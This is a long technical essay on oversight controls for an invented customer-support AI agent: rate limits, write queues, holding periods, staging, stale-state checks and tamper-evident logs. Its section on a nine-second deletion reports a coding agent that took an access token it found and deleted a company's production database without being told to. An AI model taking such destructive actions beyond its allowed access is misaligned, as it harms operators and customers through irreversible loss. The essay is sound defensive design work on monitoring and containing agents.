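Refusal has an advantage in the last row. An error comes back immediately, so the loop continues at full speed and the refusals accumulate in the log. An operator who chooses delay has to watch waiting time as well as queue length. The alarm suggested earlier, which goes off after one minute below one permit, detects both loops.

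The same alarm would go off during the legitimate task of 60 writes, which keeps the bucket empty for almost 2 minutes. This is acceptable if the alarm only alerts a person, but an automatic stop needs a longer threshold.

### What can go wrong with delay

The most serious problem is that the harness may treat a long wait as a failure. Suppose it times out a tool call after 60 seconds. In the task of 60 writes, the last 8 would wait longer than that. The harness reports 8 failures and sends those writes again while the originals are still in the queue, so the gateway eventually applies both. Some of the copies also time out and are sent again. Setting a phone number twice is harmless, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

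A timeout often doesn't show whether the action happened. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 design decisions for harnesses and tests them on his own harness. In one test, a command with a 3-second limit kept running after the harness reported a timeout, and it completed its change.

The gateway can avoid timeouts by replying immediately with a receipt, a number the harness can use to look up the outcome later. OpenPort already does this for writes that await approval. Receipts also make a looping agent easier to catch, because it no longer waits for each write to finish and so fills the queue. But the model may mistake the receipt for success and tell a customer that the new address has been saved when the write is still fifth in the queue.

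A queue also needs storage that survives a crash. Otherwise, the gateway could lose up to 50 writes it had already accepted. If it logged each intent first, it can rebuild the queue from the entries with no outcome.

Urgent work can get stuck behind unimportant writes. When a loop has filled all 50 places in the queue, the next legitimate write has to wait about 5 minutes after a place opens. Separate queues for each agent and each important tool keep the problem from spreading. HiveMind instead sorts waiting tasks by priority and, within the same priority, runs those that need the fewest resources first. It also holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one. A priority queue for writes needs a similar dependency rule, or a correction could run before the write it corrects. The operator should assign the priorities, because an agent that can mark its own writes as urgent can skip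 the queue. A command to stop the agent should never go through the queue.

### Refusing with a retry time

A refusal works much better if it includes the reason and how long to wait. In HTTP, the protocol that web services use, the status code 429 means "too many requests", and the Retry-After header can specify the wait time. OpenPort, the specification by Zhu and colleagues, requires consistent 429 replies and recommends including the wait time.

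An agent needs to know why a call was refused, because it should try again later after a rate limit but never after a refusal under a permission rule. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer. The layer's log distinguishes the two kinds of refusal. In a test with a limit of 30 calls a minute, the layer allowed the first 30 of 35 calls and logged the other 5 as rate-limit refusals.

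A 429 can have several causes. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic also returns it when usage rises sharply, even if the customer is below the normal limits. Joshi notes that the code can come from an overloaded service, where the right wait is seconds, a short rate limit, where it is about a minute, or a used-up allowance, where it may be days. His harness treats any stated wait of more than about a minute as a sign of a used-up allowance. If a gateway returns a 100-second wait to slow a task down, such a harness may therefore end the task instead.

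Giving every refused write the same retry time can cause a herd, with all of them retrying at once. Suppose the gateway refuses the 17 excess writes and sets their retry time to when the next permit arrives. One succeeds and 16 fail, then one succeeds and 15 fail, and so on, so finishing all 17 writes takes 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 retries. The gateway can avoid this by reserving a permit for each refused write and giving each its own retry time, 6 seconds apart. This is effectively a queue, with the harness holding each write until its retry time.

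When the server doesn't say how long to wait, clients usually use exponential backoff with jitter. The client roughly doubles its wait after each failure, up to a maximum, and adds a random amount so that clients don't all retry at once. HiveMind's wait before retry k is the smaller of a fixed maximum and d·2ᵏ + u, where d is the base wait and u is a random number between 0 and d. If the server sends a Retry-After header, HiveMind uses that time instead. Joshi's waits range from 0.5 to about 32 seconds, and his harness never retries a malformed request or a failed login, because waiting can't fix either.

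Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry on their own. In Joshi's harness, the part that sends requests to the model provider tries three times, and the loop around it runs up to six rounds, so one failure can lead to 18 attempts. If a harness handled refused writes the same way, the 17 writes could lead to 306 requests. Joshi's remedy is to have one function make all retry decisions and to set a single limit on the total time and number of attempts.

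The gateway also needs a rule for whether a refused write uses up permits. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2026) report in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* that rejected requests count toward the limit in most web services. Such a rule would stop the invented agent's loop after about 41 writes, because the agent retries so quickly that the bucket never regains a full permit. It would also block a legitimate task that retries too quickly, for as long as the retries continued. In this example, refused writes use no permits, and a separate rule stops agents that ignore refusals.

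Farkiani and colleagues also tested whether clients that share a limit can do better than plain backoff when the only information they get is the 429. Their server had a bucket of 100 permits that refilled at 80 a minute, enough for 500 requests in 5 minutes, and they sent it up to 800. In their adaptive method, each client runs its own token bucket. It raises its refill rate after a success, and after a 429 it roughly halves the rate and empties the bucket. In an extended version, clients also report to a shared server and learn how busy the others are.

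With 800 requests, the two methods produced 70% to 97% fewer 429 errors than plain backoff but took 12% to 28% longer to finish the whole job. The extended version had the fewest errors in all three scenarios. A simpler remedy, a fixed cap on each client's attempts per minute, was much less reliable, reducing errors by 63% on requests from a real website's log but by only 19% with 100 simulated clients.

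The tests ran on one physical machine, with a server that only multiplied two numbers, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. Still, the results suggest that several copies of an agent under a shared limit need more than ordinary backoff. Farkiani and colleagues argue against a central queue because it can itself become overloaded. That objection is fair for a public website with thousands of visitors, but weaker for a few agents whose writes already pass through one gateway.

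### Idempotency keys

Both delay and refusal can lead to repeated requests, which the gateway needs to recognize. An idempotency key is a unique label that the harness attaches to a write and reuses for every retry. The gateway stores the outcome under that key and, if the key arrives again, returns the stored outcome instead of applying the write a second time. OpenPort requires each combination of application identifier and key to identify exactly one outcome.

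The gateway must store the key when it accepts the write, because a retry may arrive while the original is still in the queue. It should also reject a known key that arrives with different contents, such as a refund of $60 where the original was for $50. The harness should create the key, because a model that rewrites the request may also generate a new key. The gateway must keep each key for longer than any client keeps retrying. Joshi suggests a deadline of about ten minutes when a person is watching and an hour or more otherwise, so keeping keys for a day leaves a good margin.

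Idempotency keys protect only against retries of the same request. If the model treats a successful refund as failed and issues another, the harness handles the second as a new write with a new key. The gateway could flag a second refund of the same amount to the same customer within a few minutes. A person should review flagged refunds, because a customer who returned two identical items is owed two identical refunds.

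### Delay, then refuse, then stop

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites slow agents down by default and block them only for malicious behaviour, but it leaves each site to set its own limits. The same approach works for an agent's writes, except that blocking has to cover faults as well as malice. The rule for the invented agent could look like this:

1. Delay a write if it can go through within 5 minutes. At 10 permits a minute, that means a queue with 50 places.
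2. Refuse further writes while the queue is full, with a 429 that states when to try again.
3. Stop the agent after 20 refusals within a minute, or after the bucket has been below one permit for 5 minutes. The gateway then rejects all its writes, discards its queue and calls a person.

The maximum wait and the queue length are one setting, because a queue with L places takes L/r seconds to empty, where r is the refill per second. The harness must be able to wait that long without timing out. If its timeout is 60 seconds, the operator has to raise the timeout, use receipts or shorten the queue to fewer than 10 places. A queue that short would refuse some of the 60 writes in the large legitimate task.

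With this rule, the loop that doesn't wait for replies fills the queue after 19 seconds and receives 20 refusals about 4 seconds later. The gateway stops it after 43 writes. The loop that waits for replies takes a little over 5 minutes to stop and makes 91 writes. Both totals are below the 100 wrong writes that the company in the earlier example could tolerate.

The gateway must discard the queue, because otherwise it would apply up to 50 more wrong writes after the stop. It should log each discarded write as cancelled so that a person can restore any that were legitimate.

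The stop should also last until a person lifts it. HiveMind uses a circuit breaker that blocks all requests when at least half of the recent ones have failed. After 10 seconds, it lets one request through as a test and resumes normal traffic if that request succeeds. This works well for a service that is temporarily down, but a looping agent's writes succeed, so the agent would pass the test and continue.

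The rule will occasionally stop an agent that is working correctly. Three normal tasks run back to back would make 120 writes in a minute, which would overflow the queue and cause about 20 refusals. To let them through, the operator would need about 70 places in the queue and a threshold of 8 minutes for the empty bucket. But the loop that waits for replies could then make about 120 wrong writes before the gateway stopped it.

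## Holding writes so that they can be cancelled

The stop rule still lets the invented agent's loop make 43 or 91 wrong writes. A holding period, the fixed wait between accepting a write and applying it, gives people time to cancel such writes before they reach a customer record.

A throttle delay depends on traffic, and a write isn't throttled if there is a permit in the bucket. A holding period applies to every write of a chosen kind, even if it is the agent's only write that day. The two waits add up, so a write that waits 2 minutes for a permit and then goes through a 20-minute hold takes effect 22 minutes after the agent requested it.

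### A deletion that took nine seconds

Rate limits don't help when a single write does all the damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to *Gone in 9 seconds*, a news report from the Australian Computer Society, the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, said that the deletion took nine seconds, that it required no confirmation, and that the latest backups were in the same volume.

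The cloud provider, Railway, already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but only when a customer made them on its dashboard. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent its request to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data, which Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and added a delay before it deletes backups.

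A hold only delays writes made through the route it covers. In a later post on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a database command destroyed a company's bookings and financial records. Someone replied that Railway's safeguards covered deleting a volume but not commands run inside the database. An operator who wants to hold deletions therefore has to list every way to delete data, including bulk updates that overwrite it with blanks.

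### Which writes deserve a hold

The main consideration is how hard a write is to undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions this way in *Revisable by Design*. A reversible action has an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, usually with some loss, as when the agent cancels a booked ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. They argue that better planning can't remove these losses once the agent has acted, and that only different tools or a different order of work can.

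Repeatability is a separate matter. A write is repeatable if applying it twice has the same result as applying it once. The gateway can safely retry a change of phone number after a crash, but it needs an idempotency key to retry a refund safely. Zhai and colleagues use the related word "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, so their first class contains no writes.

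| Write by the invented agent | Repeatable? | Undoing it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a phone number | Yes | Reversible if the gateway saved the old number | Apply at once, or hold if many records are at risk |
| Issue a refund | No | Compensable, if the customer pays it back | Hold |
| Send an email | No | Compensable at best, with a correction | Hold |
| Delete a record that has no backup | Yes | Irreversible | Hold and require approval |

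Researchers disagree about some of these labels. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents working on the same data, treats external emails and payments as irreversible. The stricter label seems safer for deciding which writes to hold, because a correction doesn't help if the first email disclosed another customer's address.

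A write can often be undone only if the gateway prepares for the undo beforehand. In CoAgent, every tool has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, a second that makes the change, and a third that can restore the earlier state. If the change would delete a database, for instance, the first part saves a full copy. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes the same precaution for file changes, configuration changes and database writes.

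Restoring an old value can do harm. If the agent enters a wrong phone number and the customer later corrects it, restoring the number from before the agent's write erases the customer's correction.

Holding reversible writes may still be worthwhile when there are many of them. The company in the earlier example could repair at most 100 records a day, and staff might call a wrong number before anyone noticed the error. The gateway should apply urgent protective writes at once, even if they take some work to undo. If the agent blocks a stolen account, for example, a 20-minute hold gives the thief 20 more minutes of access.

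### Staging a write

Staging means storing a requested change separately from the live data until the gateway applies or discards it. A gateway can do this in five steps.

1. Accept the write. After the usual checks, the gateway returns a receipt, because a 20-minute hold is longer than most harnesses will wait.
2. Store it as pending. The gateway saves the exact request, the current value of whatever it would change, and the time at which the hold ends.
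3. Show it to a reviewer, who may be a person or a checking program. A useful display has the old and new values side by side and groups the writes by task.
4. Re-check the conditions when the hold ends. The record may have changed in the meantime, or someone may have withdrawn the agent's permission.
5. Apply or discard the write, and log which of the two happened.

OpenPort, the specification by Zhu and colleagues, adds a safeguard against the gateway applying something different from what the reviewer saw. Before the agent submits a write, the gateway can summarize the write's impact and compute a hash of the tool, the arguments and the summary. If a policy requires this step and the submitted write doesn't match the hash, the gateway refuses it. This is useful with language models because a model that composes a request twice may produce two different requests. OpenPort also recommends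 storing the permission rules that applied when the agent made the request.

The reviewer should also know how to undo the write. *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that undo an agent's work after a failure by running compensating actions in reverse order. Its own design works out the recovery steps beforehand and shows them to the reviewer. If there are none, the reviewer has good reason to take more time.

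### How long to hold

The holding period has to be longer than the time people need to react. Suppose the gateway holds every write by the invented agent for 20 minutes. When the person stops the loop after 15 minutes, the first of its 190 writes isn't due for another 5 minutes, so the person can discard all 190 before any wrong value reaches a customer record.

With a 10-minute hold, the gateway has already applied the 40 + 10 × 5 = 90 writes it accepted in the first 5 minutes, and the other 100 are still pending. In general, if the hold H is shorter than the reaction time T, the gateway applies at most b + r·(T − H) wrong writes, where b is the bucket's capacity and r its refill rate.

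| Holding period | Applied when the person stops the agent | Still pending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 90 | 100 |
| 14 minutes | 50 | 140 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 190 |

A hold that is slightly too short can let many wrong writes through. A 14-minute hold is only one minute shorter than the reaction time, but it lets 50 wrong writes through because the initial burst of 40 comes due at once. Without a rate limit, a 10-minute hold would let 1,500 wrong writes through and leave 3,000 for someone to sort out.

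Stopping the agent should also pause the 20-minute hold timer on its pending writes. Otherwise, if the person spends 10 minutes sorting them, the gateway applies the first 90 during that time. Discarding all the pending writes isn't a good alternative because some may be legitimate. If the automatic stop from the previous section catches the loop after 43 writes, the gateway may also be holding 120 legitimate writes from the previous three tasks.

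During the hold, people respond to alarms, such as the one for a bucket that stays empty, or look at a few high-risk writes. They don't have to read every write, and a reviewer couldn't keep up with this agent if they tried. The agent makes up to 480 writes an hour, which would take 80 minutes to read at 10 seconds each. If every write needs a human decision, the operator needs an approval step, and the agent has to make fewer writes.

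A deletion usually needs a longer hold than an edit, because people may take longer to discover that they need the data. Railway's 48-hour hold covers a night or an ordinary weekend but not a long holiday. A common method is the soft delete, which hides the data immediately and erases it later. Its advantage over a pending deletion that leaves the data visible is that people tend to notice within minutes when a database disappears.

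### Pending writes and the steps that follow

Staging can cause an agent to repeat its own writes. If the agent changes a customer's address and then reads the record to check the result, the live record still has the old address, so the agent may treat the write as failed and request it again. The gateway can prevent this by adding the agent's pending changes to whatever the agent reads, while everyone else still sees the live data. But a staff member who looks up the customer during the hold will see the old address, and may tell the customer that nobody has changed it.

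Later steps can also depend on a pending one. The agent shouldn't email a customer that the new address is in place before the gateway has applied it, and if someone cancels the address change, the email must be cancelled too. *MemTX* (2026), a design for the stored memory of agents, blocks irreversible actions while the records they depend on are tentative. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has confirmed or withdrawn its tentative record that the customer is eligible. CoAgent similarly blocks emails and payments until every agent ahead of the current one has made its changes final.

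These rules can make a task very slow. If the email's 20-minute hold can't start until the address change's hold ends, the customer gets the email after 40 minutes. Holding the whole task as one unit shortens the wait to 20 minutes and lets a reviewer cancel both steps together.

### Cordon's task-level transactions

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an entire task like a database transaction, which applies either all of its changes or none. Cordon keeps file changes in a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read its own work, and holds emails, messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and these records together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

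The combined check can find problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both normal, but the message may pass on the secret. A filter that searches the message for the exact key could miss the secret if the agent has rephrased or encoded the text. Cordon instead traces the message back to the logs.

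Chen, Dong and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped the action before it took effect in 14 workflows and detected it afterwards in 5, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed but weaker evidence that it would stop unfamiliar failures, because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for.

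In these tests, Cordon moderately increased average task time, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, when every approval request was granted. That includes the wait for approval, which would be far longer with a human reviewer who takes several minutes. Average time instead fell to 23.64 seconds when Cordon rejected risky tasks, because those tasks ended early. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

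Discarding a failed task's changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. Two ordinary ways of restoring files with Git, which tracks file versions, left a median of 73 differences and failed every trial. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 of 15 trials.

Cordon applies a task's changes once the task passes the checks, with no fixed wait, so a wrong phone number that breaks no rule would take effect immediately. The operator of the invented agent could add a 20-minute hold after the check to give people time to catch such errors. Cordon can't undo an external action after releasing it. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message was sent, Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed, and leaves the case for a person to resolve.

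### When the world changes during the hold

A write that was correct when the agent requested it may be wrong 20 minutes later. For example, a customer may have entered a newer phone number, which the agent's pending write would replace. As an optional safeguard, OpenPort's gateway stores a hash of the record's state, or just of its version number, and compares it with the current state before applying the write. If they differ, the gateway refuses the write, and the agent should prepare a new request and get a new approval.

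This can be too strict. If the customer has changed only an email address, the record has a new version number but the agent's new phone number is still correct. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks block safe actions. They defined sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. For each, they created changes that made the action unsafe and similar changes that left it safe. They tested the checks in a simulator and in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with another program making the change just before the agent's write.

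| Condition for applying the write | Safe writes blocked despite a harmless change | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 0% |
| This record's version has not changed | 80% | 0% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% |

These PostgreSQL results are for scripted requests. Zheng and colleagues also used 3,456 requests from three small language models, and the same checks gave matching results in the simulator and the database. The percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real system would block safe work. In a more realistic test with 16 programs changing records at random times, the version check blocked safe writes in 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts, and the share rose as harmless changes became more common. The agents in that test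 waited only 0.3 seconds before writing. A 20-minute hold leaves much more time for harmless changes, so operators who use a version check should expect more unnecessary refusals on busy records.

The last check in the table depends on someone listing the right facts. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five dangers that their lists didn't include, such as an expired approval, and it let the unsafe action through every time. The version check caught three of the five because the change had updated the same record. It missed the other two, where the relevant information was in another table. A comparable case for the invented agent would be deleting a customer who has just placed an order. The order is a new entry in the orders table, so the customer's own record doesn't change.

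Adding "and the customer has no orders" to the deletion isn't always enough either. In the study's version of this case, the added condition worked if the new entry was already complete when the deletion began, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two overlapped. Making both programs lock the same record first fixed this, because one then had to wait for the other. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

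The check and the write must happen as a single database operation. When a program checked the record and then wrote in a separate step, and the record changed between the two, it let through as many unsafe writes as having no check at all. With random timing, this happened in at most 0.2% of attempts. The gateway should also store the version number itself. When it relied on the number in the model's request instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

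The explanation given with a refusal strongly affects what the agent does next. When the models learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. A refusal such as "the customer changed this number at 14:05" is therefore much more useful than "version conflict".

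### What a hold cannot prevent

Holding writes is useful only if someone checks them before the hold ends. If the invented agent's loop runs for 8 hours overnight, the gateway has applied 4,640 of its 4,840 writes by morning, and only the last 200 are still pending. Pausing the hold timer overnight would avoid this, but staff could then find up to 3,840 writes waiting after a normal night.

For irreversible writes, it is safer to treat silence as a refusal. Fokou's system does this when it requests a person's approval, and it waits five minutes by default. It also limits how many requests it sends, because people who receive too many may start approving them without thinking. A five-minute wait would be too short for the operator of the invented agent, whose staff need 15 minutes to react, so the gateway would refuse many legitimate deletions.

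Cancelling an agent's held writes also can't recall information that has already been sent. When the agent reads a customer record, the harness usually sends the record to the model provider with the next request. Some requests that look like reads also send data elsewhere. If an agent opens a web address that includes a customer's phone number, the website's owner receives the number immediately. The gateway should therefore treat requests to outside addresses as writes and hold them, or allow only addresses that the operator has approved.

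## Building a log that shows tampering

After a write goes through or someone cancels it, the log is the main record of what the agent requested and what the gateway did. Anyone who can edit that record unnoticed can hide a mistake or shift the blame. The gateway can make edits detectable, though not impossible. This requires well-chosen fields, a fixed format, a link from each entry to the one before it, and a copy of the latest hash stored outside the gateway.

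### What to record

After an incident, people want to know who did what, under which permission, and what happened as a result. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logging system for agents with eight kinds of information per event. For one write by the invented agent, they could look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Requested action | Set customer 1041's phone number to 555-0142 |
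| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules |
| Human approval | Not required |
| Action carried out | The exact database command |
| Effect | Number changed from 555-0199 |
| Sources used | Hash of the customer's email, live database |
| Software | Versions of the harness and its tools |
| Delegation | Task assigned by the support desk |

The requested action and the action carried out need separate fields because a faulty tool can turn a correct request into a wrong command. The log includes the old phone number so that staff can restore it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies from model to model and partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

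Separate fields also make the log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The text search was a crude baseline, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, and a mature logging product would do better.

The gateway splits this information between two entries for each write. The intent entry contains the request, the decision and any approval, and the outcome entry contains the command and its effect. Not every system logs refused writes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) presents a logging system for agents on personal computers that omits rejected actions by default, but concedes that security logs usually include them to reveal probing.

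### One format for every entry

Two programs can write the same record differently. One may put the customer before the amount and write the amount as "50", while the other puts the amount first and writes it as "50.0". The hashes then differ, and the log fails its check even though nobody tampered with it.

A canonical format prevents this by fixing the order of fields, the spacing, and the notation for numbers and text. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives the JSON Canonicalization Scheme as an example and adds that times, attachments and redactions also need rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary format, to avoid JSON's ambiguities.

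The format must also encode different records differently. If a program joins the fields together without marking where each one ends, a $345 refund to customer 12 and a $45 refund to customer 123 both become "12345". Including field names or lengths prevents this. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for controlling robots, also adds a fixed tag for each type of record and a version number before hashing, so that a hash of one type can't be mistaken for a hash of another. Storing the exact bytes that the gateway hashed is also sensible, because software that rebuilds an entry years later may format it differently.

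### What each layer adds

Suppose the log contains three short entries:

1. Change the phone number of customer 1041.
2. Refund $500 to customer 2210.
3. Email customer 2210 about the refund.

Someone who can edit the log's database wants the refund to look like $50. They can also replace any hash stored next to the entry, so a content hash exposes the edit only if someone has kept a copy of the original hash elsewhere. Deleting entry 2 is even easier, because the other two entries still match their own hashes.

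A hash chain links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches h₂. If someone removes entry 2 or swaps it with entry 3, the links no longer match. Kodathala's gateway also includes a sequence number in each hash, and its check reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry.

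A hash chain doesn't protect its last entry, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain revealed all of them except the edit and the deletion at the very end. The tests must have left the later hashes unchanged, because recomputing them would have hidden the tampering from the chain check at every position.

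A secret key makes recomputing the chain harder. For each entry, the gateway computes a message authentication code, which works like a hash but requires the key. A database administrator without the key can't produce valid codes for an altered chain. But the administrator can still remove the last entry, since the earlier codes remain valid. Someone who takes over the gateway also gets the key.

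*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect old log entries even after an intruder takes over the machine that writes them. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can compute all the others. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4 and can't compute the earlier keys from it. The intruder therefore can't forge a new entry 2, or cut the log back to entry 1 and continue from there. Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, and no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting the file. The trusted machine detects the damage only when it next checks the log.

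With authentication codes, anyone who can check the log can also forge it, because checking and forging use the same key. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of each agent run with a signature, a trusted time stamp and an append-only log. Its check rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. But whoever holds the private key can still sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

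An anchor can reveal tampering by someone who controls both the log and the key. After entry 3, the gateway sends h₃ and the entry count to a party that nobody can force to change them. If someone then rewrites the log, its third hash no longer matches the anchor, and if someone removes the last entry, the log has fewer entries than the anchored count.

| Change to the log | Hashes stored beside entries | Hash chain | Chain with secret key | Chain with anchor |
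|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2, leave the hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Remove entry 2, leave the hashes alone | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Remove entry 3, the last one | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Edit entry 2, recompute all hashes | Missed | Missed | Detected if the editor lacks the key | Detected |

The last column assumes that the anchor came before the tampering.

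The idea comes from work on dating digital documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a way to time-stamp a document so that its owner can't back-date it, even with the help of the time-stamping service. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained that one can show a document existed before a certain moment by causing an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. An anchor is such an event. Brömme points out that it shows only that an entry existed by the time of the anchor, and that the action itself may have happened earlier. An anchor also doesn't show whether the entry was true or complete.

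### Merkle trees and short proofs

With a plain hash chain, checking one old entry against the latest anchor requires every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. For four entries, the gateway hashes each entry, combines the four hashes into two pairs, hashes each pair, and then hashes the two results together. The final hash, called the root, depends on all four entries and can serve as the anchor.

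An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree. To check entry 3, a verifier needs the entry itself, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The verifier uses these to recompute the root, then compares it with the anchor. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier anchor. Suppose the log had four entries then and has eight now. The gateway supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If hashing the old root together with this value produces the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

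In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach presented a tree that produces both kinds of proof. They calculated that a hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, whereas their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. They also stressed that tampering goes undetected if nobody asks for proofs. Auditors have to compare the roots they receive, or a dishonest log keeper could show each of them a different history.

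The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how anyone can search these logs for suspicious certificates and audit the logs. Zhang's system builds its tree by the same rules. One rule is to put one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

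When the number of events isn't a power of two, the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues repeats the last event to fill the tree. A tree of three events then has the same root as a tree of four in which the last two are identical. Including the event count in the anchor removes the ambiguity.

The invented agent makes at most 11,520 writes a day. At that rate, with two log entries per write, its log reaches a million entries in about six weeks. An ordinary computer can recheck a plain chain of that size within minutes, so the operator doesn't need a tree for internal checks. A tree becomes useful when an outsider has to verify one customer's entry without receiving everyone else's.

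### How often to anchor

Someone who takes over the gateway can rewrite any entry made since the last anchor. Schneier and Kelsey therefore tie the interval between anchors to how often the operator expects a break-in. The token bucket limits how many writes can accumulate in that interval. With one entry per write and an anchor every 5 minutes, an attacker can rewrite at most 40 + 10 × 5 = 90 entries undetected. If the gateway logs intents and outcomes separately, and all writes have the same holding period, the maximum is 180.

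Anchoring every minute would still leave up to 50 entries exposed, because a single burst can contain 40. Anchoring once an hour would leave up to 640. The bucket doesn't limit refusals, which also produce entries, so the gateway should anchor early if the log grows by more than, say, 200 entries.

A 20-minute hold makes the 5-minute anchoring interval safer, because the gateway has normally anchored the intent well before the write takes effect. An intruder who arrives after the anchoring can't remove that entry without detection. For high-impact actions that take effect at once, Brömme suggests anchoring each event individually or immediately, and anchoring routine events in periodic batches.

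The right place for the anchor depends on who needs to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that agree on an intermediary can use a time-stamping service or a transparency log. A public blockchain is worth considering if they can't agree on one. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate from measurements on a test network that 1,000 anchors cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring the invented agent's log every 5 minutes would cost about 66 cents a day on the cheaper network and almost $2,000 a day on Ethereum. These projections rely on assumed fees and an assumed exchange rate.

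An operator who wants time to alter the log could delay the next anchor. The gateway should therefore send one on schedule even when there are no new entries, and the recipient should raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive.

### Several processes writing at once

If two gateway processes both read h₃ as the latest hash, each may add its own fourth entry. The chain then forks, and the check reports a break although nobody has tampered. The usual solution is to let a single process add entries one at a time. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this, as does Metere (2026) in *enclawed*, a security-hardened gateway for personal assistants.

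Operators with several gateways can instead give each its own chain. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that such machines regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. Someone who alters one log then has to alter the others to hide the change.

Entries appear in the order the log received them, which may differ from the order of the events. If a script sends 40 writes in parallel, entry 12 may describe a write that reached the database after the one in entry 13. Bindschaedler and colleagues give events that ran at the same time a shared tag, so that investigators don't mistake their order for cause and effect.

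### Deleting personal data

Suppose customer 1041 asks the company to erase her data. If the operator deletes her phone number from an entry in the chain, the check fails from then on. The gateway can avoid this by encrypting personal details, storing them separately, and putting only their hash in the chained entry. The operator can later delete the details, and the check will still pass. Kodathala's gateway works this way and also logs the erasure. Anyone can still see when the gateway allowed the write, but not what the new number was.

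Backups may contain further copies of the encrypted details, so the operator should also destroy the encryption key. Which key to destroy depends on how the system creates its keys. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the rest. But anyone with the batch key can recompute a deleted event key, so the operator has to re-encrypt whatever should remain readable and then destroy the batch key. A random key for each customer would make erasure requests simpler.

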